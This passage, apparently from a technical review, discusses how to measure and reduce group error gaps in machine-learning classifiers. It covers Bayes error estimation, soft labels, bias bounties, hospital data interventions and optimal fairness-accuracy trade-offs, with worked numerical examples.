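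*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) is more cautious and counts only the part of a gap that sampling noise cannot plausibly explain. If a subgroup differs from everyone else by 8 points, with a confidence interval from 3 to 13, its "significant excess" is 3 points. If the interval includes zero, the significant excess is zero. An optimal model can have a large significant excess, so this does not measure error above the Bayes error. A small group can also score zero just because its interval is wide.

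### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes as the training set grows. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each group, using the formula

$$\text{error}(n) = \alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta,$$

where n is the number of training cases. The first term shrinks towards zero and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

They tested the method on the Adult data with a random forest that did not use sex as an input. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men and women in false negative rates fell by 40%. According to the fitted curves, the gaps with unlimited data would be about 0.04 for false negatives and 0.08 for false positives. With the full training set of about 26,000 people, the gaps were 0.06 and 0.08. More data would therefore remove about a third of the gap in false negatives and essentially none of the gap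 in false positives.

These two limits are not the gaps of a Bayes-optimal model, because δ also includes any bias that the random forest would still have with unlimited data. A remaining gap in false positive rates also does not show that something is wrong, because men in these data are nearly three times as likely as women to earn over $50,000, and a higher base rate can raise the false positive rate even for a Bayes-optimal model.

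In another experiment, a model that predicted the ratings in book reviews had a squared error of 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Judging from the curves, more reviews of books by women, the less represented group, might close the gap completely here.

Chen and colleagues warn that δ is often hard to estimate because the first term dominates at realistic sample sizes. Suppose a group's error is 23.3% with 1,000 training cases, about 20% with 4,000 and 18.6% with 16,000. These figures fit a curve that levels off at 17%, but they also fit one that levels off at 15%. Between 1,000 and 16,000 cases, the curves differ by at most about 0.3 points, which is less than the sampling error in most test sets. Yet data beyond 16,000 cases could remove 1.6 points of error if the 17% curve is right and 3.6 points if the 15% curve is right. An estimated gap between two groups combines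 the uncertainty of two such curves.

The power law may also be wrong. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) finds that learning curves rise in places, or steepen where they should flatten, more often than researchers had thought. An earlier, smaller survey had concluded that the large majority of curves fall steadily and flatten out, which *LCDB 1.1* calls premature. Developers should therefore check that a curve predicts the error at their largest sample before extrapolating beyond it. Rescaling the inputs can sometimes fix a badly behaved curve.

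### Bounds on the Bayes error

Instead of extrapolating a model's error, an analyst can try to estimate the Bayes error from the data directly. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training case, is useful for this because its error has a known relation to the optimum. With unlimited data, its error e lies between the Bayes error β and 2β(1 − β). Solving for β gives

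$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2e}}{2} \;\le\; \beta \;\le\; e.$$

If the rule is wrong 19% of the time, for example, the Bayes error is between about 10% and 19%. Chen and colleagues applied a version with five neighbours to the Adult data, along with two methods based on the statistical distance between people with and without the outcome:

| Method | Bayes error, men | Bayes error, women |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
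| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.001 to 0.040 | 0.001 to 0.027 |
| Mahalanobis distance | At most 0.29 | At most 0.13 |

Every method gives a higher upper limit for men than for women. The nearest-neighbour intervals do not overlap, and Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that noise may contribute substantially to the gap in error rates. But the first two rows of the table are inconsistent, since the lowest nearest-neighbour value for men, 0.10, is far above the highest Bhattacharyya value, 0.040. The same is true for women, so at least one method must give incorrect results for these data.

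Even if the nearest-neighbour bounds are right, they are too wide to settle the question. The Bayes error for men could exceed that for women by anywhere from 3 to 15 points. The random forest's error rates differed by 8.5 points, plus or minus 6.9. Noise could account for the whole gap or for well under half of it. The difference in noise could also be larger than the gap, in which case the model would have more excess error for women, which would hide part of the difference in Bayes error.

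All estimates of noise share this weakness. Chen and colleagues note that none is guaranteed to converge without further assumptions about the data. When inputs are detailed, hardly any two people have the same ones. An analyst then cannot tell from the data whether outcomes are partly random, in which case the Bayes error is high, or follow an intricate rule exactly, in which case it is zero. The bounds assume that similar people have similar risks, which is less plausible when each person has 105 features, as in this experiment.

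*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) avoids this problem by defining the causes of a gap differently. Its algorithm searches for subgroups where a model performs differently and classifies each difference as bias or variance. Bias means that predictions are too high or too low on average, and variance is the spread of one model's errors around that average. Debelak interprets high variance as a failure to learn a group's features as well as the majority's, but the spread of errors also includes noise. In the worked example, the optimal scores have an error variance of 0.178 in group A and 0.127 in group B. Given enough data, the algorithm would report a difference in variance between these groups even though no model could do better for either. The algorithm is useful for finding subgroups with unusual errors, but it does not show whether better fitting would help them.

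Analysts can get some idea of where noise is high without estimating it. Chen and colleagues divided people into clusters and looked for those with the largest gaps in error between groups. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54% and 46%. The available variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, a finer classification of managerial jobs could help. In a second experiment, a model predicted deaths using clinical notes from 25,879 intensive-care patients. Among patients with cancer, its error ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Developers can try new variables in clusters like these, although the gaps could also come from a poor fit.

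### Soft labels

A soft label is a probability of the outcome for a particular case, such as a doctor's estimate that a patient has a 30% chance of being ill. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) use soft labels to estimate the Bayes error without training a model. The Bayes error is the average of min(C, 1 − C), so they take the smaller of each person's label and 1 minus that label, and average these values over the sample.

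The method does not need anyone's inputs, so a hospital could use it without sharing medical records. The researchers applied it to acceptance decisions at a machine learning conference, using reviewers' scores but nothing from the papers themselves. Each year's estimate of the Bayes error for predicting acceptance was between 6.8% and 9.6%.

If the probabilities are exact, the estimate is right on average, and with 10,000 labels it has a 95% chance of being within 0.7 points of the truth. For a group with only 100 labels, that margin is 6.8 points. Sharma and colleagues define the soft label as the probability given both the inputs and the group, as a step towards estimating the best accuracy possible under fairness constraints. Averaging these labels within each group gives the Bayes error of the group-aware optimum.

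Nobody has the exact probabilities. One substitute is to ask several people for a yes or no on each case and use the share who say yes. Ishida and colleagues proved that random errors in soft labels generally distort the estimate of the Bayes error, even if the errors average zero. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed that averaged votes always push the estimate downwards, because a few votes can easily be unanimous about an uncertain case, which then counts as a certain one. With only one vote per case, the estimated Bayes error is zero.

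This bias can differ between groups. Suppose three doctors vote on each person in the worked example, and each votes yes with a probability equal to the person's true risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True Bayes error | 26% | 17% |
| Expected estimate from three votes per person | 17.8% | 12.7% |
| Excess error that an optimal model would appear to have | 8.2 points | 4.3 points |

An analyst would wrongly conclude that a perfectly fitted model falls short of the optimum in both groups, and by more in group A. The bias is larger there because more people have a risk near one half. With 50 votes per person, the bias would be less than a quarter of a point in either group. Ushio and colleagues derived a limit on the bias that reflects this pattern. For an image dataset with about 50 votes per picture, their limit was below 0.3 points, compared with 56 points under the earlier theory.

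Ishida and colleagues also found a way to remove the bias completely, but it requires knowing whether the true probability for each person in the sample is above or below one half, which is equivalent to knowing the optimal decision for that person.

More votes do not help if the voters face a different problem from the model. In the image dataset, people sorted tiny, blurred versions of pictures, while the original labels came from collecting full-size pictures by search term. The voters were therefore less certain, which raised the estimated Bayes error. A Vision Transformer, a type of neural network, separated animals from other objects with an error of 0.05%, below the estimated minimum. When Ishida and colleagues tested the network against labels drawn from the voters' answers, its error rose to that minimum or slightly above it. In medicine, the mismatch could instead make the estimated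 Bayes error too low. A doctor who examines a patient in person may be more certain than any model could be from the patient's records, and the doctor's soft labels would then make the model's excess error look too large.

Ushio and colleagues tried to correct distorted labels by calibrating them against actual outcomes, but they point out that calibrated labels can still give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. If half the population has the outcome and the inputs reveal exactly who does, the Bayes error is zero. A soft label of 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated in this case but gives an estimate of 50%.

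For the same reason, an analyst cannot measure a model's excess error from the model's own scores. If a model is calibrated, the average of min(R, 1 − R) is its error rate at a threshold of one half. Ji and colleagues could therefore use corrected scores to measure a model's accuracy, but an analyst who treats this average as the Bayes error will always find an excess of zero. In group B, for example, the flat scores give an estimate of 23%, which is the model's actual error and 6 points above the optimum. Sharma and colleagues took the soft labels for one of their experiments from a logistic regression, so those labels miss whatever the regression failed to learn.

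One calibration method, isotonic calibration, does come with a guarantee. It orders people by their soft labels and then finds the rising sequence of probabilities that best fits the actual outcomes. Ushio and colleagues proved that the resulting estimate approaches the Bayes error as long as the original labels rank people correctly by true risk. This requirement is weaker than having exact probabilities but still demanding, and the flat scores fail it because they don't rank people in group B at all. Isotonic calibration also performed well on six real datasets, where the researchers added known amounts of label noise and checked whether the estimates rose accordingly. An analyst comparing groups should calibrate each one separately, since doctors might overestimate risk in one group and underestimate it in another.

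### Proving excess error with a better model

No model can have a true error below the Bayes error, which is why the Vision Transformer's result revealed a bad estimate of the Bayes error. The same fact provides the most reliable evidence of excess error in a group. If another model with the same inputs has a lower error in that group, the original model's excess error is at least the difference between the two models' errors.

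Globus-Harris and colleagues define a "certificate of sub-optimality" as a group paired with a model that does better on that group than the model being evaluated. For example, one model gives everyone in group B a score of 0.23. Group B paired with another model that errs on 17% of the group is a certificate, and it proves that the first model's error on group B is at least 6 percentage points above the optimum. A certificate exists for every model that is not Bayes-optimal, but someone has to find it.

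They propose a bias bounty, in which outsiders look for certificates and are paid in proportion to the size of the group and of the improvement. A certificate must include a better model as well as a group, which rules out groups that are simply hard to predict, such as photographs of covered faces in face recognition. The organisers test each submission on data they have held back, and guard against people who submit repeatedly until something passes by luck. If the improvement is real, the updated system uses the new model for people in that group and the old one for everyone else. When groups overlap, the system keeps earlier versions so that it can undo any harm to a group it has already improved.

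Each accepted submission reduces the overall error by at least the group's share of the population times the improvement. If the organisers accept only submissions that lower the overall error by at least 1 percentage point, they can accept at most 100, so the process ends either at the Bayes-optimal model or at one that the participants cannot improve. Globus-Harris and colleagues held a preliminary event with a class of undergraduates and also propose algorithms that could search for improvements.

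A bounty can end before the model is optimal, because the participants may have too little data from the group to train a better one. Chen and colleagues had this problem when they trained a separate model for each group. The error rose in both groups because neither model could learn from the other group's data. A real improvement may also be too small to detect. If a group has 200 people in the test data and two models disagree about 10% of them, the margin of error on the difference in their error rates is more than 4 percentage points, so an improvement of 3 points could easily be luck.

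Another one-sided test uses calibration. A model is multicalibrated if its scores are calibrated within each of a large collection of subgroups, which may overlap. A Bayes-optimal model is calibrated within every subgroup that its inputs define, so miscalibration in any of them proves excess error. The test also shows how much error recalibration would remove. If everyone in a subgroup has a score of r but a share r + d of them have the outcome, adding d to their scores would lower their average squared loss by d².

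The flat scores pass a calibration check on group B as a whole. But an auditor who checked the 100 people with a risk of 0.8 separately would find that 80% of them have the outcome, which is 57 percentage points above their score. Correcting their scores would lower the group's squared loss by 0.1 × 0.57², or 0.032, out of a total excess of 0.05. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that earlier researchers had shown how to repair such failures with little or no loss of accuracy. An audit that finds no failures establishes calibration only on the subgroups the auditor tried, and a failure in a small subgroup might go unnoticed.

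### Adding data from other hospitals

When resampling or a learning curve suggests that a model has high variance in a group, the standard advice is to collect more data. Chen and colleagues meant more cases from the same source, but hospitals have often already used all their own records, so in practice the additional data has to come from other hospitals.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested what happens then. For each of 12 American hospitals with intensive-care units, they trained a model on records from 1,000 of its patients. They then added 1,000 patients from one of the hospitals to the training data and measured the change in accuracy by ethnic group. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of added hospital. The last three columns show the change when they also recalibrated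 the scores after training.

| Choice of added data | Black | Other | White | Black, recalibrated | Other, recalibrated | White, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

Doubling the data usually helped a little, but a poorly chosen source hurt about as much as a well-chosen one helped. The effects also varied by patient group within a hospital. At one hospital, adding data from any source raised accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly always lowered it for patients in the "Other" category. Adding patients from the same hospital generally helped but was rarely the best option.

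Tan and colleagues found no reliable benefit from choosing the source hospital with the most patients from the group in question, the one where that group made up the largest share, or the one whose patients most resembled the target group. These results fit the conclusion of *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that fairness researchers overemphasize underrepresentation in training data compared with other faults.

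A better guide was the difference between the share of a group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome. If a model flags 30% of a group in which 10% have the outcome, it must be wrong about at least 20% of the group. Additions that reduced this difference tended to raise accuracy in the minority groups. To use this rule, a hospital must train a model with each possible source and test it on its own patients. The rule could also lead the hospital to reject a good model, since the optimal model in the worked example flags 10% of group B although 23% have the outcome.

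Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing data carefully and then recalibrating works best, improving both the best and the worst cases. Their averages fully support this only for white patients. For Black patients and those in the "Other" category, recalibration made the worst case worse. This may be because they recalibrated on the same mixture of hospitals they had trained on, so the correction might not suit the test hospital.

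Some of the swings may also be due to chance. Each test set had 400 patients, and at the hospital where the "Other" category fared badly, about 5% of patients were in that category. A typical test set would therefore contain about 20 of them, and one patient could change the category's measured accuracy by 5 percentage points. Averaging over five splits of the data, as Tan and colleagues did, reduces this noise but does not remove it. A hospital that wants to know whether outside data harm a small group may need to gather more test cases from that group before gathering more training cases.

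## The best attainable trade-off between fairness and accuracy

A hospital may decide that its model must find the same share of ill patients in every group, even if this causes more mistakes overall. Part of the model's excess error then results from that decision, so comparing the model with the Bayes-optimal model would be misleading. A better benchmark is the most accurate model that meets the hospital's requirement.

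In the worked example, the optimal model finds 64% of the people with the outcome in group A and 35% in group B. To reach 64% in group B, it would have to find 147 of the 230 people with the outcome. It already finds 80 of them among the people with a risk of 0.8. It can find the other 67 with the fewest false alarms among the 200 people with a risk of 0.4, of whom 80 have the outcome. The hospital therefore has to flag 168 of these 200 people (84%), chosen at random. This removes 67 missed cases but adds 101 false alarms. The error rate in group B rises from 17% to 20.4%, and the total error rate from 21.5% to 23.2%.

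The hospital could instead lower the rate in group A to 35% by no longer flagging about 183 people with a risk of 0.8. That would add about 110 mistakes rather than 34.

### Why the thresholds differ

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derives the best rule for constraints of this kind. It uses a 1933 result by Neyman and Pearson that identifies the most powerful statistical test with a limited rate of false alarms. Both problems involve maximizing one sum while keeping another within a limit.

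Flagging a person with true risk C adds 1 − C expected false alarms and removes C expected missed cases, so it changes the expected number of mistakes by 1 − 2C. Without a constraint, the best model flags everyone with a risk above one half, because this change is then negative.

Now suppose the model pays a price t for each unit by which the true positive rate in group A exceeds the rate in group B. Let $p_{A,1}$ be the share of the whole population who are in group A and have the outcome, and define $p_{B,1}$ similarly. Flagging someone in group A widens the gap in proportion to $C/p_{A,1}$, so the full cost is $1 - 2C + tC/p_{A,1}$. Flagging someone in group B narrows the gap, and the last term becomes $-tC/p_{B,1}$. The model should flag a person whenever the cost is negative, which gives the thresholds

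$$C > \frac{1}{2 - t/p_{A,1}} \ \text{ in group A}, \qquad C > \frac{1}{2 + t/p_{B,1}} \ \text{ in group B}.$$

In the worked example, $p_{A,1}$ is 0.25 and $p_{B,1}$ is 0.115. A Lagrange multiplier of 0.0575 gives thresholds of 0.565 for group A and 0.40 for group B. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.565 changes no decisions in group A, because nobody there has a risk between those values.

Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of each group. Everyone flagged now counts equally, whatever their risk, so $1/p_a$ replaces $C/p_{a,1}$, where $p_a$ is the group's share of the population. The thresholds are

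$$C > \frac12 + \frac{t}{2p_A} \ \text{ in group A}, \qquad C > \frac12 - \frac{t}{2p_B} \ \text{ in group B}.$$

(One corollary in the 2024 paper has $p_a$ instead of $2p_a$, but its main theorem implies the version above.) The threshold moves further for the smaller group. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) explain in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* that the size of each shift depends on the group's size, because smaller shifts preserve more accuracy. Moving a large group's threshold changes the decisions about more people.

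The next table compares the optimal rules in the worked example.

| Requirement | Threshold, A | Threshold, B | Error, A | Error, B | Total error | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 26% | 17% | 21.5% | 64% | 35% |
| Equal true positive rates | 0.565 | 0.40 | 26% | 20.4% | 23.2% | 64% | 64% |
| Demographic parity | 0.80 | 0.20 | 32% | 21% | 26.5% | 48% | 70% |
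| Equal true positive rates, group not visible | Flags nobody | Flags nobody | 50% | 23% | 36.5% | 0% | 0% |

Under demographic parity, the model flags 30% of each group, including three quarters of the people in group A with a risk of 0.8. This reduces accuracy more than equalizing true positive rates does, and the group that had the lower true positive rate now has the higher one, so enforcing one fairness constraint can make the model worse on the other.

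The last steps towards parity reduce accuracy the most. The unconstrained model flags 40% of group A and 10% of group B. Closing the first 20 points of that gap adds 40 mistakes, and closing the last 10 adds 60. Zeng and colleagues proved that for all constraints of this type, each further reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as an equal reduction before it.

Two of these rules need a lottery because many people have a risk exactly at the threshold. If risks varied continuously, almost nobody would be at the threshold, and the best rule would not need a lottery.

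The last row of the table shows the result when the model does not receive group membership and so must treat everyone at the same risk level alike. It could still equalise the true positive rates by flagging some people at each level, but every way of doing so makes more mistakes than flagging nobody. The constraint therefore lowers accuracy by 15 points, compared with 1.7 points when the model receives group membership.

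Zeng and colleagues turned their formulas into three methods. Developers can estimate each person's risk and then search for the group thresholds that meet the fairness constraint, or they can give false alarms and missed cases different weights for each group during training. They can also resample the training data so that an ordinary threshold of one half produces the fair rule. In group B, for example, they would keep cases at 1.5 times the rate of non-cases, which turns a risk of 0.4 into one of 0.5. Selection bias can accidentally distort training data in the same way.

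### The shape of the frontier

A hospital might care about the gap in error rates instead. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, study this trade-off without choosing a balance between fairness and accuracy. In their framework, one model dominates another if it has lower error in both groups and a smaller gap between those errors. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the pairs of group errors that no achievable pair dominates. It includes the preferred pairs of someone who wants the fewest mistakes overall, someone who wants the worse-off group to do as well as possible, and someone who cares only about the gap.

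If the inputs reveal group membership, a designer can set each group's error separately. Every point on the frontier then gives the worse-off group its lowest possible error, and the points differ only in the other group's error. In the worked example, group A's error stays at 26%, while group B's can be anywhere from 17% to 26%. Someone who cares only about the gap would choose 26% for both, which adds 90 mistakes in group B without helping anyone in group A.

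If the inputs do not reveal the group, the shape of the trade-off depends on whether the inputs are what Liang and colleagues call group-balanced. Inputs are group-balanced if each group's best model has a lower error in that group than in the other, and group-skewed otherwise. The worked example is group-skewed because the same model is best for both groups and has a higher error in group A.

Concern about the gap can sometimes justify a change that raises both groups' errors if the inputs are group-skewed, but never if they are group-balanced. In the example, a group-blind model can close the gap by also flagging a random 22.5% of the people with a risk of 0.1, which raises the error rate to 29.6% in both groups. This point is on the group-blind frontier, although a model given group membership could equalise the error rates at 26%.

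Liang and colleagues also consider a regulator who controls the inputs while someone else builds the most accurate model from them. The regulator can ban an input, such as test scores in college admissions, or blur it, for instance by adding noise. They proved that if the model may use group membership, banning any other input that matters for the decision makes every such regulator worse off, whatever balance of fairness and accuracy the regulator prefers, and blurring it is always better. If the model may not use group membership, a complete ban can be the best choice for some regulators. When they wrote, only some states, such as California and Michigan, prohibited the use of race in admissions, but that restriction has applied much more widely since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision.

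### How close existing methods come

By 2022 researchers had published nearly 400 algorithms for making models fairer. Wang and colleagues asked how much room for improvement remained. They call the limit that the data impose "aleatoric discrimination" and measure it by the highest accuracy any model could reach under a given fairness constraint. "Epistemic discrimination" is the amount by which a real model falls short of that limit. In the worked example, the limit under equal true positive rates is an accuracy of 76.8%, so a model that met the constraint with 72% accuracy would have an epistemic discrimination of 4.8 points.

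The limit alone is a poor measure of discrimination. If two groups were identical and their outcomes hard to predict, the highest possible accuracy would be low even though the model treated the groups alike. The drop in accuracy from the unconstrained optimum, 1.7 points in the example, is a better measure of the conflict between fairness and accuracy.

Searching every possible model would be impossible, so Wang and colleagues work with each group's true and false positive rates. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, there are four such rates, and they determine a model's accuracy and fairness. Not every combination of rates is achievable. For instance, if the inputs carried no information about the outcome or the group, all four rates would have to be equal. The algorithm starts with a set that includes some unachievable combinations and finds the most accurate one that meets the fairness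 constraint. It then checks whether a model using the inputs could achieve that combination. If not, the algorithm adds the condition that the combination violates most and tries again.

Apart from estimation error, the estimated limit can only be too optimistic, and no real model's accuracy can exceed the true limit, so the true limit lies between the estimate and the accuracy of the best real model. On the Adult income data and the COMPAS data, Wang and colleagues found that two leading methods, one that enforces fairness during training and one that adjusts a finished model's predictions, came very close to the estimated limit over a range of fairness levels. They conclude that inventing new methods for such datasets brings diminishing returns.

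This is good evidence that the methods handle the trade-off well when data are plentiful. It provides little evidence about small samples, because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same complete dataset, as if it were the whole population.

To make the data worse for one group, they then erased inputs at random and filled each gap with that input's most common value. The probability of erasing each input was 10% for men in the Adult data and white defendants in the COMPAS data, and 10%, 50% or 70% for women and Black defendants. As more values went missing, the limit fell, and so did the accuracy of the method that enforces fairness during training. The constraint requires similar error rates in both groups, so a model that can no longer predict well for one group must also do worse for the other. A better algorithm could not exceed the new limit, but recording the missing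 values could raise it.

Results for deep image classifiers are less encouraging. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested a range of fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of face photographs. The methods reduced the gaps in true positive rates between men and women, but they lowered accuracy for both groups, including the one that was already worse off. All but one also lowered the true positive rates for both groups.

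A model's error can be split into noise, bias and variance. A large neural network can fit its training images almost perfectly in both groups, so a constraint that demands equal errors on the training data has almost nothing to correct. The gap between groups on new images comes mainly from variance, which such a constraint does not reduce. A method can still narrow the gap by making the model worse, since a model that guesses at random has the same true positive rate in both groups.

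Zietlow and colleagues set the noise to zero because the dataset has only one label per image, but that does not strictly imply zero noise. If people would disagree about a blurred face, its single recorded label depends partly on chance, and even the best model will sometimes fail to predict it. Their argument needs only the weaker assumption that noise contributes little to the gap.

Photographs of faces usually reveal a person's sex, so Liang and colleagues' result for inputs that reveal the group should roughly apply. In that result, the worse-off group has its lowest possible error everywhere on the fairness-accuracy frontier. A method that raises this group's error above an ordinary network's is therefore not on the frontier, and some other model would be at least as accurate for both groups, with a smaller gap in error between them.

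In these tests, only creating more training images helped the worse-off group. Zietlow and colleagues used a generative network to blend each photograph with similar ones that had the same label. The adaptive version of this method creates extra images for whichever group is doing worst. With 10,000 original images and two groups, it raised the lowest group accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9%. The gap in true positive rates also grew, from 23 to 25 points, so this small improvement would have been a setback by the usual fairness measure.

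The gain was larger when the researchers used 160,000 images and formed four groups by combining sex with the label. The lowest group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, so there is a trade-off for these finer groups. The researchers recommend that developers report the accuracy of the worst-off group, because a smaller gap between groups does not show that anyone is better off.

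### Estimating the frontier from soft labels

An analyst can estimate the ordinary Bayes error from soft labels alone, and Sharma and colleagues extended this approach to models under a fairness constraint. Their method uses only each person's soft label and group, and it does not involve training a fair model.

The method divides the labels into two parts. The first part supplies estimates of the group sizes and base rates, which determine each group's threshold at a given price t. The second part shows what those thresholds would do. A model that flagged nobody would have an error rate equal to the overall base rate π, and each flagged person with soft label c changes the expected number of mistakes by 1 − 2c. The estimated error rate is therefore

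$$\hat R = \hat\pi + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \text{ flagged}} (1 - 2c_i),$$

where N is the number of labels in the second part. The true positive rate in a group is the sum of the soft labels of its flagged members, divided by the sum for the whole group.

As the penalty rises, the gap between the groups shrinks steadily and eventually reverses, so the algorithm searches for the right penalty by repeatedly halving an interval. For equal true positive rates, it can start with the interval from zero to the larger of $p_{A,1}$ and $p_{B,1}$, because above that penalty the rule flags nobody in the group that began with the advantage. Each penalty it tries gives one point on the frontier.

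This search would fail in the worked example. As the price rises past 0.0575, the rule goes from flagging none of the 200 people in group B with a risk of 0.4 to flagging all of them. The gap is 29 points just before this jump, and just after it group B's rate is 5.6 points higher than group A's. Sharma and colleagues rule out such jumps by assuming that soft labels vary continuously within each group.

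Sharma and colleagues proved that, with exact soft labels, the estimated thresholds, error rates and gaps approach their true values as the number of labels grows. The guarantees are weaker for small groups and high penalties. Guaranteeing an estimated error rate within 1 point of its true value with 95% probability would take about 860,000 labels for the second part alone, although far fewer may be enough in practice. The guarantees apply to a penalty fixed in advance, but the search picks each new penalty after looking at the data. The researchers point out that an analyst can avoid this problem by testing a fixed list of penalties.

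The experiments used three sources of soft labels: artificial data with known probabilities, people's votes on small pictures, and a logistic regression fitted to the Adult data. Over five runs, the estimated frontier had a lower error at each level of fairness than three of the four existing methods it was compared with, and varied least from run to run.

The fourth method, MIFPO, which handles only demographic parity, gave even lower errors in almost all cases. Sharma and colleagues explain that it optimises a different lower bound, which need not match the true frontier. This is plausible, but only the experiments on artificial data can show which estimate is closer to the truth. A correct frontier should lie below every real model's error, but this check cannot rule out an estimate that is too low, which matters because averaging a limited number of votes is known to push estimates of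 the Bayes error downwards.

Several methods in the comparison also stayed above the Bayes error even when the fairness constraint was too loose to matter. Sharma and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause.

The estimated frontier describes models that use group membership. A lender that is not allowed to use race could fall well short of it even if its model has no flaws. In the worked example, the method would set a target error rate of 23.2%, but the lowest error rate possible for a group-blind model with equal true positive rates is 36.5%.

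### What limited data do to the intended balance

The frontier of Liang and colleagues assumes that the designer knows exactly how inputs, outcomes and groups are distributed. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney ask what happens when the designer has to learn this from a sample. They consider a red and a blue group that must share one linear model. In group g the outcome is

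$$Y = X^\top \beta_g + \varepsilon_g,$$

where $\beta_g$ contains the group's true coefficients and $\varepsilon_g$ is noise with variance $\sigma_g^2$. A planner chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 and wants the model that minimises λ times the red group's squared error plus 1 − λ times the blue group's. If the groups have equal noise, varying λ traces the entire frontier. The best coefficients are

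$$\beta_\lambda = \big(\lambda\Sigma_r + (1-\lambda)\Sigma_b\big)^{-1}\big(\lambda\Sigma_r\beta_r + (1-\lambda)\Sigma_b\beta_b\big),$$

where $\Sigma_g$ describes how widely the inputs are spread in group g.

Suppose there is one input, with a true slope of 1 in the red group and 2 in the blue group. The input's average square is 1 in the red group and 4 in the blue group. If the groups are weighted equally, the best shared slope is 1.8, which is closer to the blue group's slope because the same mistake in the slope adds more error in that group. The table shows how much more error each group has than it would with its own best slope.

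| Shared slope | Red group | Blue group | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (the planner's target) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.400 |
| 1.7 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.425 |
| 1.9 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.425 |

If the sample gives a slope of 1.7, the weighted average error rises by only 0.025, but the blue group's error rises by 0.20 and the red group's falls by 0.15. More data shrink the rise in the average much faster than the changes in the two groups' errors. With a slope that is wrong by 0.01, the average would rise by 0.00025, while each group's error would still change by about 0.016. This is because the target slope minimizes the weighted average, which is nearly flat around that point, but doesn't minimize either group's error.

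Fallah and colleagues proved that, in a simple version of the model with large samples, each group has close to a 50% chance of doing better than the planner intended.

How the planner should fit the model depends on what the planner knows about the inputs. A lender may have the characteristics of every applicant but repayment records for only a few. It can then estimate each group's coefficients separately and combine them with the formula above, using the known spreads. This method's expected loss does not depend on how much the groups' coefficients differ, and no other method has a smaller worst-case expected loss.

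If the planner has to estimate the spreads too, the best approach, up to a constant factor, is to fit one weighted regression to all the data. Estimating the spreads adds another source of error. If the blue group's average squared input happens to be 3 in the sample instead of 4, even a planner who knew both slopes exactly would choose 1.75 instead of 1.8. This error would not matter if the two slopes were the same.

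When all the inputs in a group have a similar spread, the expected increase in the weighted error is at most a constant times

$$\underbrace{\frac{d}{\rho_\lambda^2}\sum_{g}\frac{(w_g\,\sigma_g\,\rho_g)^2}{n_g}}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{d\,(w_r w_b)^2(\rho_r\rho_b)^4}{\rho_\lambda^6}\,\lVert\beta_r-\beta_b\rVert^2\sum_{g}\frac{1}{n_g}}_{\text{bias}}.$$

Here d is the number of inputs, $w_r = \lambda$ and $w_b = 1-\lambda$ are the groups' weights, $n_g$ is the sample size in group g, $\rho_g^2$ is the typical average square of an input in that group, and $\rho_\lambda^2$ is the weighted average of $\rho_r^2$ and $\rho_b^2$. The variance comes from uncertainty about the coefficients, and the bias from uncertainty about the spreads. This bias shrinks as the sample grows, unlike the bias in Chen and colleagues' formula.

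The two terms call for different samples. If every observation costs the same, the variance is smallest when

$$\frac{n_r}{n_b} = \frac{\lambda\,\sigma_r\,\rho_r}{(1-\lambda)\,\sigma_b\,\rho_b}.$$

The planner should collect more data from a group that has a larger weight, noisier outcomes or more widely spread inputs. With equal weights and noise, the planner in the example above should sample twice as many people from the blue group. But the bias is smallest when the samples are the same size, provided that extreme inputs are about as common in both groups. The more the groups' coefficients differ, the more evenly the planner should sample, even if one group has a larger weight.

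Simulations with normally distributed inputs were consistent with these rules. When the spreads were known, the predicted best share of red observations was 73%, and the lowest error occurred at 71%. When the spreads were unknown, the best share moved towards 50% as the groups became more different.

In two other simulations, the models had 15 inputs and the planner gave both groups equal weight. When the blue group's inputs were more widely spread, estimation raised its error more than the red group's, even though each group had 30 people. When the spreads were equal but the red group had 50 people and the blue group had 30, both groups' errors rose by about the same amount.

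Fallah and colleagues also found the point on the true frontier closest to each fitted model and calculated the weight that point implied. Very small weights on a group came out larger than the planner chose, and very large ones came out smaller. Some of this shift is unavoidable at the ends of the frontier, since the implied weight can't be higher than 1. The simulations also used very small samples relative to the number of inputs, so the shifts would be smaller for most lenders or hospitals.

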